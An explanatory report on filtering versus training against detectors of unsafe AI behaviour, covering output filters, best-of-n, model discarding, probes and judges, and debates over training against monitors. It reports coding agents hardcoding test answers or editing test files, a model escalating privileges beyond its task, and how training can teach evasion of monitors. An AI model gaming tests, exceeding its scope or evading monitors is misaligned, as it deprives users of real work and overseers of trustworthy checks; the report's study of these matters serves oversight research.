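# Filtering versus training as ways to remove unsafe AI behaviour, and what each selects for

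## The ways to use a detector of unsafe behaviour

Developers of AI systems have two broad ways to remove unsafe behaviour once they can recognise it. They can filter, which means discarding whatever a test flags, whether that is a single answer, an example in the training data, or an entire model. Or they can train the model so that the test flags it less often. This report calls any such test a *detector*, whether it is a person reading the output, a line of code that checks for a forbidden command, or another AI model. Every detector misses something, so both approaches leave some failures behind, and researchers disagree mostly about those failures. Some argue that training against a detector teaches a model to fail in ways the detector misses, and that filtering with the same detector does not. Others suspect that filtering also favours failures the detector misses, because it too is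 a form of selection.

### A model, a failure and a detector

A language model writes piece by piece. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word); the software draws one, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of those steps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, use the standard notation, with x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the model:

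π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model can usually give many different responses to the same prompt, some of them bad. How often it misbehaves depends on how likely those bad responses are.

A coding assistant told to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might usually repair the program but sometimes tamper with the tests. Such tampering is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists several varieties, including changing the test files or the expected outputs, and writing code that works only for the tests the agent can see.

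Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, measured how often coding agents cheat on programming tests. They gave the agents hard problems, each with a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and let them edit every file. On 145 well-posed problems, the agents seldom cheated outright. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test answers in 0.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%, while Google's Gemini CLI hardcoded none but altered the test file in 0.7%. On nine flawed problems, where the tests contradicted the task or rejected some valid answers, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but the results suggest that the rate depends strongly on the task.

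The same study compared three automatic detectors, and each made different errors. A check for edits to the test files wrongly flagged six runs in which Gemini solved the problem correctly but deleted the test script, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up. Test cases that the agents never saw failed to catch three Claude Code solutions that used a shortcut, which passed those tests but was wrong in general. A *judge*, meaning a language model that grades or flags another model's output, did better. GPT-5 in that role wrongly flagged one solution on the well-posed problems and missed no known case of reward hacking. However, the set held only 12 known cases, and Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the solutions that no detector had flagged, so the count would probably leave out a failure that every detector missed.

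A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes. Probes and judges typically return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag.

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable behaviour that it flags. Improving one usually worsens the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for a detector that checks a coding assistant's commands before they run. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17% (a true positive rate of 83%), measured on only 52 dangerous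 actions.

People can also act as detectors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

A true positive rate is an average over kinds of failure, so it can conceal large differences between them. The file-edit check, for example, catches overwritten test files but misses shortcut solutions. A *visible failure* is unsafe behaviour that the detector in use usually flags, and a *hidden failure* is unsafe behaviour that it usually misses. A hidden failure may become visible with a different detector. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, makes a related distinction. Test hardcoding that a model learns during training should show up in the training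 records, but a search of those records may not reveal misbehaviour that comes from an unbalanced mix of individually harmless examples.

### Filtering the assistant's answers

The simplest use of a detector is as an *output filter*. The assistant finishes its patch, and the detector flags it for editing the tests, so the user never receives it. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities, so the assistant is just as likely to tamper with the tests in a new session.

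Within a session, though, a verdict can affect the model's next attempt through text that the model reads. With each block, Anthropic's filter sends the assistant a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and calls in a person. The verdicts' effect on the model ends with the session.

A developer who needs an answer every time can draw more than one candidate. *Rejection sampling* draws candidates until one passes the test. *Best-of-n* draws n candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. If each draw starts from the same prompt, a flagged patch doesn't affect the next one. The assistant keeps producing the same distribution of patches, but the user sees a skewed selection from it, and with best-of-n the skew increases as n grows.

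One reason not to rely on an output filter alone is that it has to run for as long as the product is in use. Daniel Ziegler, interviewed in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), pointed out that a really good check might require running the AI many times or consulting several people. A developer can do that during training but probably not for every answer in deployment, so the model itself has to become reliable.

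### What a training step does

For any given answer, software can calculate which small change to the weights would make that answer more probable. A *gradient update* makes such a change, or its opposite, in proportion to how good the answer was. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the step to two factors:

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

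The first factor, Ψ, is a score, and the second is the direction that makes the answer more likely. A positive score makes the answer more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Because the same weights produce every answer, the step also changes the probability of similar answers. The formula does not determine how far the effect of training on one answer that overwrites a test file carries over to other ways of cheating, and much of the later evidence is about this.

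In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward function scores the answers, the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights, and the cycle repeats. This is normally *on-policy* training, which Zhao and colleagues define as learning from outputs that the current model has just produced. The "policy" is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing its next token. *Off-policy* training learns from anything else, such as human demonstrations, another model's answers, or the same model's answers from an earlier stage. In the simplest case, the training data is a fixed set of examples.

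Off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely produce on its own, while on-policy data corrects what it actually does. A detector judges a fixed set of examples only once, but in on-policy training it also judges the new patches that the updated model writes, and any form of tampering it misses feeds into the next update.

### Putting the verdict into the weights

A developer who wants an assistant to imitate patches written by human programmers can use the detector to remove the patches it flags before training. This changes the training data and therefore the weights, but the programmers don't write new patches in response.

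Filtering works differently when the assistant wrote the patches itself. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the assistant writes many patches, the detector discards the ones it flags, and the assistant trains on the rest. Lambert, in the 2025 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. No flagged patch enters an update, but the detector's verdicts still affect the weights. Probabilities sum to one, so making the unflagged patches more likely makes other answers less likely overall. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) shows that training on answers that pass a correctness check approximates a reinforcement learning update in which passing the check is the reward, provided that right and wrong answers push the weights equally in opposite directions at the steps where they differ.

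The distinction between filtering and training is even less clear when the cycle of sampling, filtering and training is repeated. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) discusses an argument by Samineni and colleagues that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, amounts under the usual assumptions to repeated filtered fine-tuning. The version of filtered fine-tuning that they found comparable to GRPO in performance uses failing samples as well as passing ones.

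The phrase "training against a detector" is therefore ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it does not directly train against the monitors for its reinforcement learning, though it uses the same tools to filter fine-tuning data. In the same document, it lists filtering transcripts from earlier models as an exception to its rule against training on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Both descriptions are defensible, because whether filtering counts as training against a detector depends largely on who wrote the data and whether the cycle of filtering and training repeats.

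A *penalty* is more direct. The developer lowers the reward for flagged outputs during reinforcement learning, and the model learns from being flagged. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built something close to the running example: a small model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems and can earn full marks by overwriting its tests. At each step it writes 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and GRPO strengthens the answers that score above their group's average. Wong and colleagues then applied their detectors, a probe and a judge, in three ways:

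- a penalty in proportion to the detector's score;
- a fixed penalty for any answer above a threshold, which they set so that about 5% of acceptable answers would trip it;
- *screening*, which drops flagged answers from the training step, so that the model learns nothing directly from them.

Under all three, a tampered answer that the detector misses still receives its full reward and becomes more probable. Because the training is on-policy, the model generates its later answers with weights that this reward has already changed. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of catching reward hacking while a model is still writing its code, calls this a feedback loop because optimisation alters the behaviour that the detector has to recognise. How often the loop leads the model to evade the detector has to be measured by experiment, and the results differ between penalties and screening.

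In principle, a developer could also assign negative scores to flagged examples in a fixed set. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that a plain gradient method damages the model's performance more the further the examples are from what the current model would write, and that negatively scored examples need special handling.

*Adversarial training* adds a search for inputs on which the model fails. Testers look for these inputs, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Testers of the coding assistant might notice that it tampers mostly when honest success is impossible, as on the nine flawed problems, and build a few hundred impossible tasks where the right response is to report the problem. The developer uses the detector's verdicts to update the weights, and the testers use them to search the updated model for remaining failures. Anthropic did something similar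 with Mythos Preview. Early use inside the company turned up cases of the model escalating its own privileges and exceeding the scope of its task, so the developers added training environments that provoke and penalise those behaviours.

### Discarding the whole model

A developer can also run the detector only after training is over. If the finished assistant tampers too often, the developer scraps it and trains another by a different method. The detector's flags affect only which model the developer keeps, and are never used in a training update. The 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares this procedure with penalising a model during training for failing the same test, and argues that the two have quite different effects.

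The detector's verdict on one candidate has some influence on the next if the developer adjusts recipes after seeing which earlier ones scored well. The essay concedes that this is closer to real practice than taking recipes from a list without regard to earlier scores, which would prevent any such influence.

Developers can limit the leak with a *held-out test*, a detector that they keep out of training and use only to check the result. Anthropic describes three layers. The outer layer is monitoring, which developers don't use for training or for trying out fixes. When the monitoring exposes a problem, they build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and test their fixes on that. They draw the training data from a third source. Information from the monitoring still reaches the model eventually, through people who have read the findings.

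### Which failures remain

An invented example shows what "favouring hidden failures" could mean. An assistant handles 1,000 similar tasks and tampers in 100 of them, 80 times visibly and 20 times in a hidden way. The detector flags 90% of the visible failures, 10% of the hidden ones and 5% of the honest patches. An output filter then lets through 8 visible failures and 18 hidden ones. Hidden failures rise from 20% to 69% of all failures, although there are fewer of them than before and the model itself has not changed. If the developer redraws until every task has a patch that passes, about 9 visible and 20 hidden failures reach users, because some of the replacement patches also contain failures that the detector misses.

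Suppose the developer instead trains on the verdicts, and the new model produces 8 visible failures per 1,000 tasks. It might also produce 3 hidden failures, if training had mostly stopped it from tampering, or 70, if tampering still earned reward and only visible tampering was penalised. The detector would flag about 57 patches in the first case (49 false alarms) and about 60 in the second (46 false alarms), so the developer could hardly tell the two models apart by the number of flags.

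Evaluating any use of a detector therefore means asking which kind of failure the procedure has favoured among those that remain, and against what baseline. A larger *share* of hidden failures is weak evidence of anything, since even a filter on an unchanged model raises that share. The *number* of hidden failures is more informative when compared with the number the original model produced, or the number the same detector would have let through as a filter.

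## The argument for testing against a detector instead of training against it

Matt MacDermott argued in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (March 2025) that a developer who detects misbehaviour can discard the model, and is not limited to stopping or training against the detector. The case for discarding it rests on a short calculation.

The calculation uses invented numbers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the wider debate, restates them. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an *aligned* model, one that pursues what its developers intend. 90% of aligned models pass a test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. For any misaligned model that fails, a small change to the weights would give a model that passes but is still misaligned.

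Suppose the developer works through 100 ideas and discards every model that fails. Nine of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the 18 survivors are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds(aligned | passes) = odds(aligned) × P(passes | aligned) / P(passes | misaligned)

Here that is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds.

If the developer instead trains models with a penalty for failing the test, nearly every model will pass. MacDermott thinks probably only 10% of them will be aligned, the same share as without the test, because a misaligned model can avoid the penalty by making the small change and staying misaligned.

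The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as MacDermott says, a guess about the path that gradient updates take through the weights. A penalty acts throughout training, so it might align some models that would otherwise have ended up misaligned. Most of the replies to MacDermott are mainly about how often that happens.

The essay illustrates the difference with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Both use the same test, translating one sentence. Alice asks strangers on a street corner, and the first who manages it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by who wants the money looks up the translation. Bob learns almost nothing about whether that person speaks French, because candidates could adapt to the test before taking it.

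### What a survivor costs

Only 18% of the models pass, so the developer trains about 5.6 models for each one that passes, and that model is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. Suppose the developer adds a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. Out of 1,000 models, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass both tests, so 90% of the models that pass would be aligned, and the developer would train about 11 models for each one that passes.

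That figure depends heavily on the two tests being independent. If misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second test half the time, instead of a tenth of the time, only 64% of the surviving models are aligned. Two judges built from the same language model might well miss the same misaligned models.

The starting odds matter just as much. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of ideas give an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then a survivor has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Better tests help, but the bill rises quickly:

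| Share of ideas that give an aligned model | Independent tests, each 90% accurate | Share of survivors that are aligned | Trainings per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 90% | 11 |
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 45% | 56 |
| 1% | 3 | 88% | 121 |

The calculation also treats training ideas as independent, but they probably succeed or fail together, because they come from the same research community and tend to share an architecture and most of their training data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A developer who keeps training until a model passes the test will always get one eventually, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time. That is no better than MacDermott's guess for training against the test.

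The test is still informative in that case if the developer counts the failures. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If one model fails before another passes, the chance that the passing model is aligned drops to 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. For this developer, a run of failures is therefore a reason to doubt the whole list of ideas. MacDermott accepts that discarding models helps only when some of the ideas work and others don't.

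### Fewer failures, more of them hidden

The same arithmetic applies to single outputs. The following example shows when redrawing or training adds hidden failures. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 900 are good, 90 are visible failures and 10 are hidden failures. The filter catches 95% of the visible failures and 10% of the hidden ones, and wrongly blocks 2% of the good outputs.

| | Before the filter | After the filter | After redrawing to 1,000 |
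|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 900 | 882 | 985 |
| Visible failures | 90 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Hidden failures | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Failures as a share of outputs | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Hidden failures as a share of failures | 10% | 67% | 67% |

As with the coding assistant's patches, the filter increases the share of failures that are hidden, in this case from a tenth to two thirds, even though the number of hidden failures falls slightly.

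If the developer replaces each blocked output with a new one until 1,000 have passed, the number of hidden failures changes by a factor of P(passes | hidden) / P(passes). In this example the factor is 0.9/0.8955, so the number stays at almost exactly 10. But if a model mostly fails, few outputs pass, and the replacements bring in many more hidden failures.

Whole models are such a case, because a developer needs one model to release and keeps training new ones until one passes. Under MacDermott's numbers, the chance that a model is misaligned in a way the test would miss is 9% for a model taken at random and 50% for a model that passes. Testing cuts the overall risk of releasing a misaligned model from 90% to 50%, but all the remaining risk comes from hidden misalignment. The claim that filtering doesn't favour hidden failures therefore needs a qualification. Filtering never makes a failure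 in any individual model or output harder to detect, but repeated drawing can make the developer more likely to release a model with a hidden failure.

Whether training does better than the filter depends on what replaces the failures it removes. Suppose that training against the same detector also removes 95% of the visible failures, or 85.5 per 1,000 outputs. Some of those become good behaviour, and some may become failures that the detector misses. Suppose too that the training generalises and halves the original 10 hidden failures. The trained model then has fewer hidden failures than the filter's 9 only if less than about 5% of the removed visible failures have become hidden ones. Visible failures start out nine times as common as hidden ones, so even a low rate of conversion cancels a large benefit. MacDermott in effect guesses that nearly all of the removed failures become hidden.

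### When the test guides the search

MacDermott's calculation also leaves out how earlier scores influence a real developer's next idea. Statisticians have studied the same problem with a *holdout set*, which is data an analyst keeps out of training to estimate how well a model will do on new cases. If the analyst designs each new model in response to the last score, information about the holdout set leaks into the models.

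*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs every model before testing any of them with one who designs each model after seeing the previous scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares the worst cases. With k models and n test examples, the first experimenter's measured errors can differ from the true errors by roughly √(log k / n). For the second experimenter, the gap can be roughly √(k / n), which is exponentially worse in k. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 models and 10,000 examples the gap could be about 2 percentage points for the first experimenter and 10 for the second.

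*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of an ordinary-looking procedure that produces a badly misleading holdout score. Each data point had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Half of the points served as a training set and half as a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a classifier that predicted each label by a vote among the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on both halves.

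Their remedy is to limit what the analyst learns from the holdout set. One of their methods checks whether a result from the training set also holds on the holdout set, and if it does, the analyst learns only that it does. A series of m yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^m ways, so the risk that the next test misleads is at most 2^m times what it would be for a model chosen in advance.

This is partly reassuring for MacDermott's developer. A developer who sees only a pass or a fail, and stops at the first pass, knows only that every earlier idea has failed when choosing the next one. They could have written out the whole list of ideas beforehand, so the original calculation stands. Information leaks through anything else the developer sees, such as the exact score or transcripts showing how the model failed. These details are also what a developer most needs to think of a better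 idea.

In practice, reusing a test set has done less damage than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied over 100 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly against one holdout set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for the same kind of harm when developers tune a model's settings, and found none in about 60% of tuning runs and some in the rest.

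Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran a more controlled version in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the model that scored best on a validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, and on most benchmarks the effect was statistically detectable with only about three combinations to choose from. But the average inflation was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the architectures barely changed.

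Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test data to check how bad overfitting could get, and every architecture scored between 98.9% and 100%. Using the test data to choose among 30 finished models had distorted the result slightly, while training on it made it worthless as a measure. This comes close to demonstrating MacDermott's distinction directly, although on image and language classification rather than misaligned behaviour. It also tests the easy case, because they drew their settings at random and did not let earlier scores guide later choices.

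None of these studies bears on a detector's blind spots. A holdout set is a finite sample, so a model can do well on it by luck, which a fresh sample will expose. But a judge that always misses a certain kind of tampering will miss it on fresh prompts too. A developer who keeps choosing ideas with better scores could therefore drift towards that tampering without scores on the old test and a new one diverging. Only a different kind of detector would reveal the drift.

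One explanation Fregonara and colleagues mention for the mild results is that models built for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so hundreds of candidates amount to only a few real alternatives. This similarity protects a test set from overuse, but it also makes the candidates likely to be misaligned together, in which case discarding the ones that fail achieves little.

### Why training rewards what the detector misses

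The case against training on a detector is older than MacDermott's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In point 27, Yudkowsky writes that training against a detector that reads a model's thoughts pushes partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He does not estimate there how the pressure divides between the two, and the conversion arithmetic above depends entirely on that division.

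*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a rule that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, based on this worry in 2025. Under this rule, a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on any technique for reading how it did so. Developers use these techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on them would make them useless where they are most needed. Mowshowitz calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

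John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on outputs. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so the product gets worse even though the dashboard shows fewer errors. Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the ratings become its reward. In one real case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp to the human rater.

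People overlook some kinds of mistake more than others, and training on their ratings selects for the kinds they overlook, even if the model isn't trying to deceive them. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, so a method that makes problems harder to see undermines that process.

A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that such training partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and that the argument works only if one has already ruled out that the fixing is enough. Wentworth answered that companies will train away easily noticed problems whether or not safety researchers help, so research on the method adds nothing. This answer addresses how researchers should spend their time but leaves open how many hidden failures the training adds. Wentworth also assumes that the visible failures do get fixed.

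### The reply that all training uses a proxy

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks critics apply the rule selectively. *Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside a model, and probes are among its tools. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda points out that every training method optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the desired behaviour. By current convention, this is acceptable for outputs but discouraged for the chain of thought, and hardly anyone tries it with the internals. Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and where it belongs depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

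Nanda also describes when training against a detector should work. Gradient descent, the repeated application of gradient updates, tends to find whatever is easiest to learn that does well on the task. If the model can do well only by defeating the detector, the detector has to withstand the full pressure of training. If the model could also do well by behaving as intended, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. For the coding assistant that sometimes tampers with its tests, a penalty for tampering may well tip it towards honest work on problems it can solve honestly. When the tests contradict the task, no honest patch earns the reward, so the same penalty favours tampering that the detector misses.

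The weak point in MacDermott's set-up is that its assumptions don't settle which model training will find. MacDermott assumes that each misaligned model that fails the test is very close to a misaligned one that passes, and then guesses that training will find that one. But the outcome also depends on the distance to the nearest *aligned* model and on the rest of the training objective, which may already favour one or the other. The stage of training could matter too, because a model early in training may be unable to evade a test that a finished one would evade easily. An early penalty might therefore shape what the model becomes before it is capable of evasion.

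Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, disagrees that the objection to training on internals is arbitrary. Schoen argues that developers need to keep a detector that wasn't used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. But a developer who trains on the internals and then sees no more bad behaviour has nothing left to check, and the obvious possibility is that the model now has internals that the detector used in training can't read.

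Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, which need not fail together. If training defeats a simple linear probe, a non-linear one might still work, and a probe for one concept might survive when a probe for another does not. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet good enough to serve as the final check that critics want to protect, and does not trust any existing lie detector. If that is right, training on internals would put less at risk today than critics fear. But interpretability may become much better, so its current limits are a weak reason to give it up as a check.

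### Which detectors to hold back

The disagreement has narrowed, since Schoen and Nanda both want to keep some detector out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends collecting varied detectors, training on some and keeping the rest for evaluation. A detector used in training provides little evidence about the finished model, because a model that is still misaligned will mostly have learned to pass it. A held-out detector remains informative to the extent that it catches what the training detectors miss.

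By MacDermott's numbers, a developer who uses two independent tests as filters gets survivors that are 90% aligned, with 11 training runs per survivor. Another developer trains against the first test and filters with the second. If training against the first test teaches only evasion, 10% of models are aligned, as before, and the second test raises that to 50% among survivors, with 5.6 training runs per survivor. If it instead raises the aligned share to 50%, the second test raises that to 90% among survivors, with only two training runs per survivor. So training against one test can match the pure filter with far fewer training runs, but only if it makes aligned models several times more common.

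Both results assume that training against the first test doesn't change the second test's accuracy. If the learned evasion carries over, so that misaligned models pass the second test half the time, the figures fall from 50% to 17% and from 90% to 64%. How far evasion carries over between detectors may therefore matter more than whether a developer trains against them.

Nanda guesses that the effect of training against a detector depends partly on whether the developer updates the detector along the way. Training against a frozen probe may shift the model's internal representations away from that one probe, and the developer can then probably fit a new probe to the finished model. Refitting the probe every 100 steps and continuing to train would put pressure on whether any probe can read the model. Unfortunately, Nanda adds, refitting would probably also make the penalty more effective. One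 commenter objected that a model that has evaded a linear probe once may keep doing so in ways that a new linear probe can detect. Nanda replied that repeated refitting will eventually break the ability to probe.

A similar disagreement, with no evidence offered on either side, concerns how to use the probe's score in training. The developer can calculate directly which change in the weights would lower the score, or can use the score only as part of a reward. Nanda finds the reward less worrying because it gives the model less precise information about the probe. A commenter guessed that the reward is more worrying, because a precise signal would teach the model to defeat one specific probe, while a reward would teach it a more general habit that also works against other probes.

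Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that a fixed detector can keep an AI well behaved in the long run. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports an exchange in which he considers a future AI that keeps learning after release and is regularly trained against an unchanging judge. He argues that powerful training will teach the AI to fool the judge, while gentle training will eventually fail to undo the drift caused by the rest of its learning. The essay is more hopeful that drift and correction could balance, especially with several different judges.

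Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees that using an interpretability tool's output in training deserves its bad reputation, but argues that the human brain does something similar safely. On this account, people's beliefs change when their predictions turn out wrong, and their desires change in response to rewards that depend partly on what they believe. The rewards never change the beliefs they depend on, so they give the brain no incentive to disguise those beliefs. An AI built the same way would need separate parameters for beliefs and desires, and nobody knows how to separate them in a language model.

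Other proposals change what the developer does with a flag. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having the judge describe the misbehaviour in general terms, extracting a principle from the description and training the model to reason from it. This is meant to teach the model to avoid variants that the judge would have missed, which a penalty alone gives it no reason to avoid. The essay is more supportive of training away reward hacking and careless work than scheming (deliberate deception of the developers), and says that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not release it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes training on interpretability tools only once, at the very end, and keeping the earlier version of the model for evaluation, because selection repeated over many rounds would favour whatever evades the tools.

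While these questions are open, Schoen expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to cure reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it teaches concealment. This still worries Schoen, who thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda believes outside researchers could fairly easily provide evidence that a technique teaches concealment, but would want more than proof that a model had learned to evade some probe. The researchers would also have to show either that the technique had failed to improve the model's behaviour or that it had broken a probe that developers needed.

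## How far best-of-n, rejection and reinforcement learning can shift a model

The methods differ enormously in how strongly they can favour a hidden failure that a model already produces occasionally. We can calculate this limit in advance, but not how often training will teach a model new ways to hide its failures. Suppose a model produces a particular hidden failure on some task with probability 1 in 100,000. Best-of-16 can raise this to at most 16 in 100,000, whereas reinforcement learning can in principle make the same failure the model's usual answer.

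### Selecting from an unchanged model

If p(y) is the model's original probability of giving output y, and the detector always passes y, rejection sampling changes that probability to

p(y) / P(pass)

where P(pass) is the share of all draws that pass. Every surviving output gets the same multiplier, so rejection sampling cannot favour one survivor over another. If 90% of draws pass, the hidden failure goes from 1 to about 1.1 in 100,000. If only 1% pass, it goes to 100 in 100,000, which is why redrawing adds so many hidden failures when a model mostly fails.

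Best-of-n also ranks the candidates, so it can favour some over others, but only to a limited extent. It can return the hidden failure only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times p(y). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. For best-of-n to return y, all n draws must score no higher than y, but they must not all score lower:

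P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

If no two outputs have the same score, F(y) − F⁻(y) is p(y). Since aⁿ − bⁿ equals (a − b) times a sum of n terms, and none of those terms exceeds 1 here, best-of-n returns y with probability at most n × p(y). Only rare outputs with nearly the highest scores come close to this limit. With n = 16, a rare output with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

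KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, it helps to replace each output's score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. If every individual output is improbable, the percentile of a single draw is spread evenly over that range, and the percentile of the best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so

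KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. For long answers, where any exact wording is very improbable, the formula is usually close. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a wider family of divergences. The strictest of these depends on the largest ratio of new to old probability, and its bound is log n, which corresponds to the n-fold ceiling on that ratio.

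KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it can still let a particular output become much more likely. Another distribution could stay within the same 1.84 nats of the original model and give the hidden failure a probability of 20%, over a thousand times the maximum under best-of-16.

### The optimum that reinforcement learning approaches

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, so that the model maximises

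average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the original model. The best possible solution multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its reward r(y):

p*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is p* because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ p*). The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence is smallest when the new model equals p*.

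Now suppose that the hidden failure earns one more unit of reward than any other output, and that all the others earn the same. The optimum multiplies its odds by exp(1/β):

| Method | Multiplier on the odds | Probability of the hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.001% |
| Best-of-16 | at most about 16 | at most 0.016% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 148 | 0.15% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 22,000 | 18% |
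| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.05 | 485 million | 99.98% |

A model that nearly always produces the failure is about 11.5 nats from the original. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this distance is about 0.58 units of reward, which is less than the one unit the model receives for the failure.

The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses their size. Best-of-n treats an output that narrowly beats all the others the same as one that beats them by a wide margin. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse selection with each score replaced by its percentile. With these percentiles as the reward in reinforcement learning, the optimum at β = 0.05 would raise no output's probability more than about 20-fold. Khalaf and colleagues also show that a version of best-of-n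 with a randomly varying n comes within 0.007 nats of this percentile-based optimum. The lack of a ceiling in reinforcement learning therefore comes from the reward scale, not from training as such.

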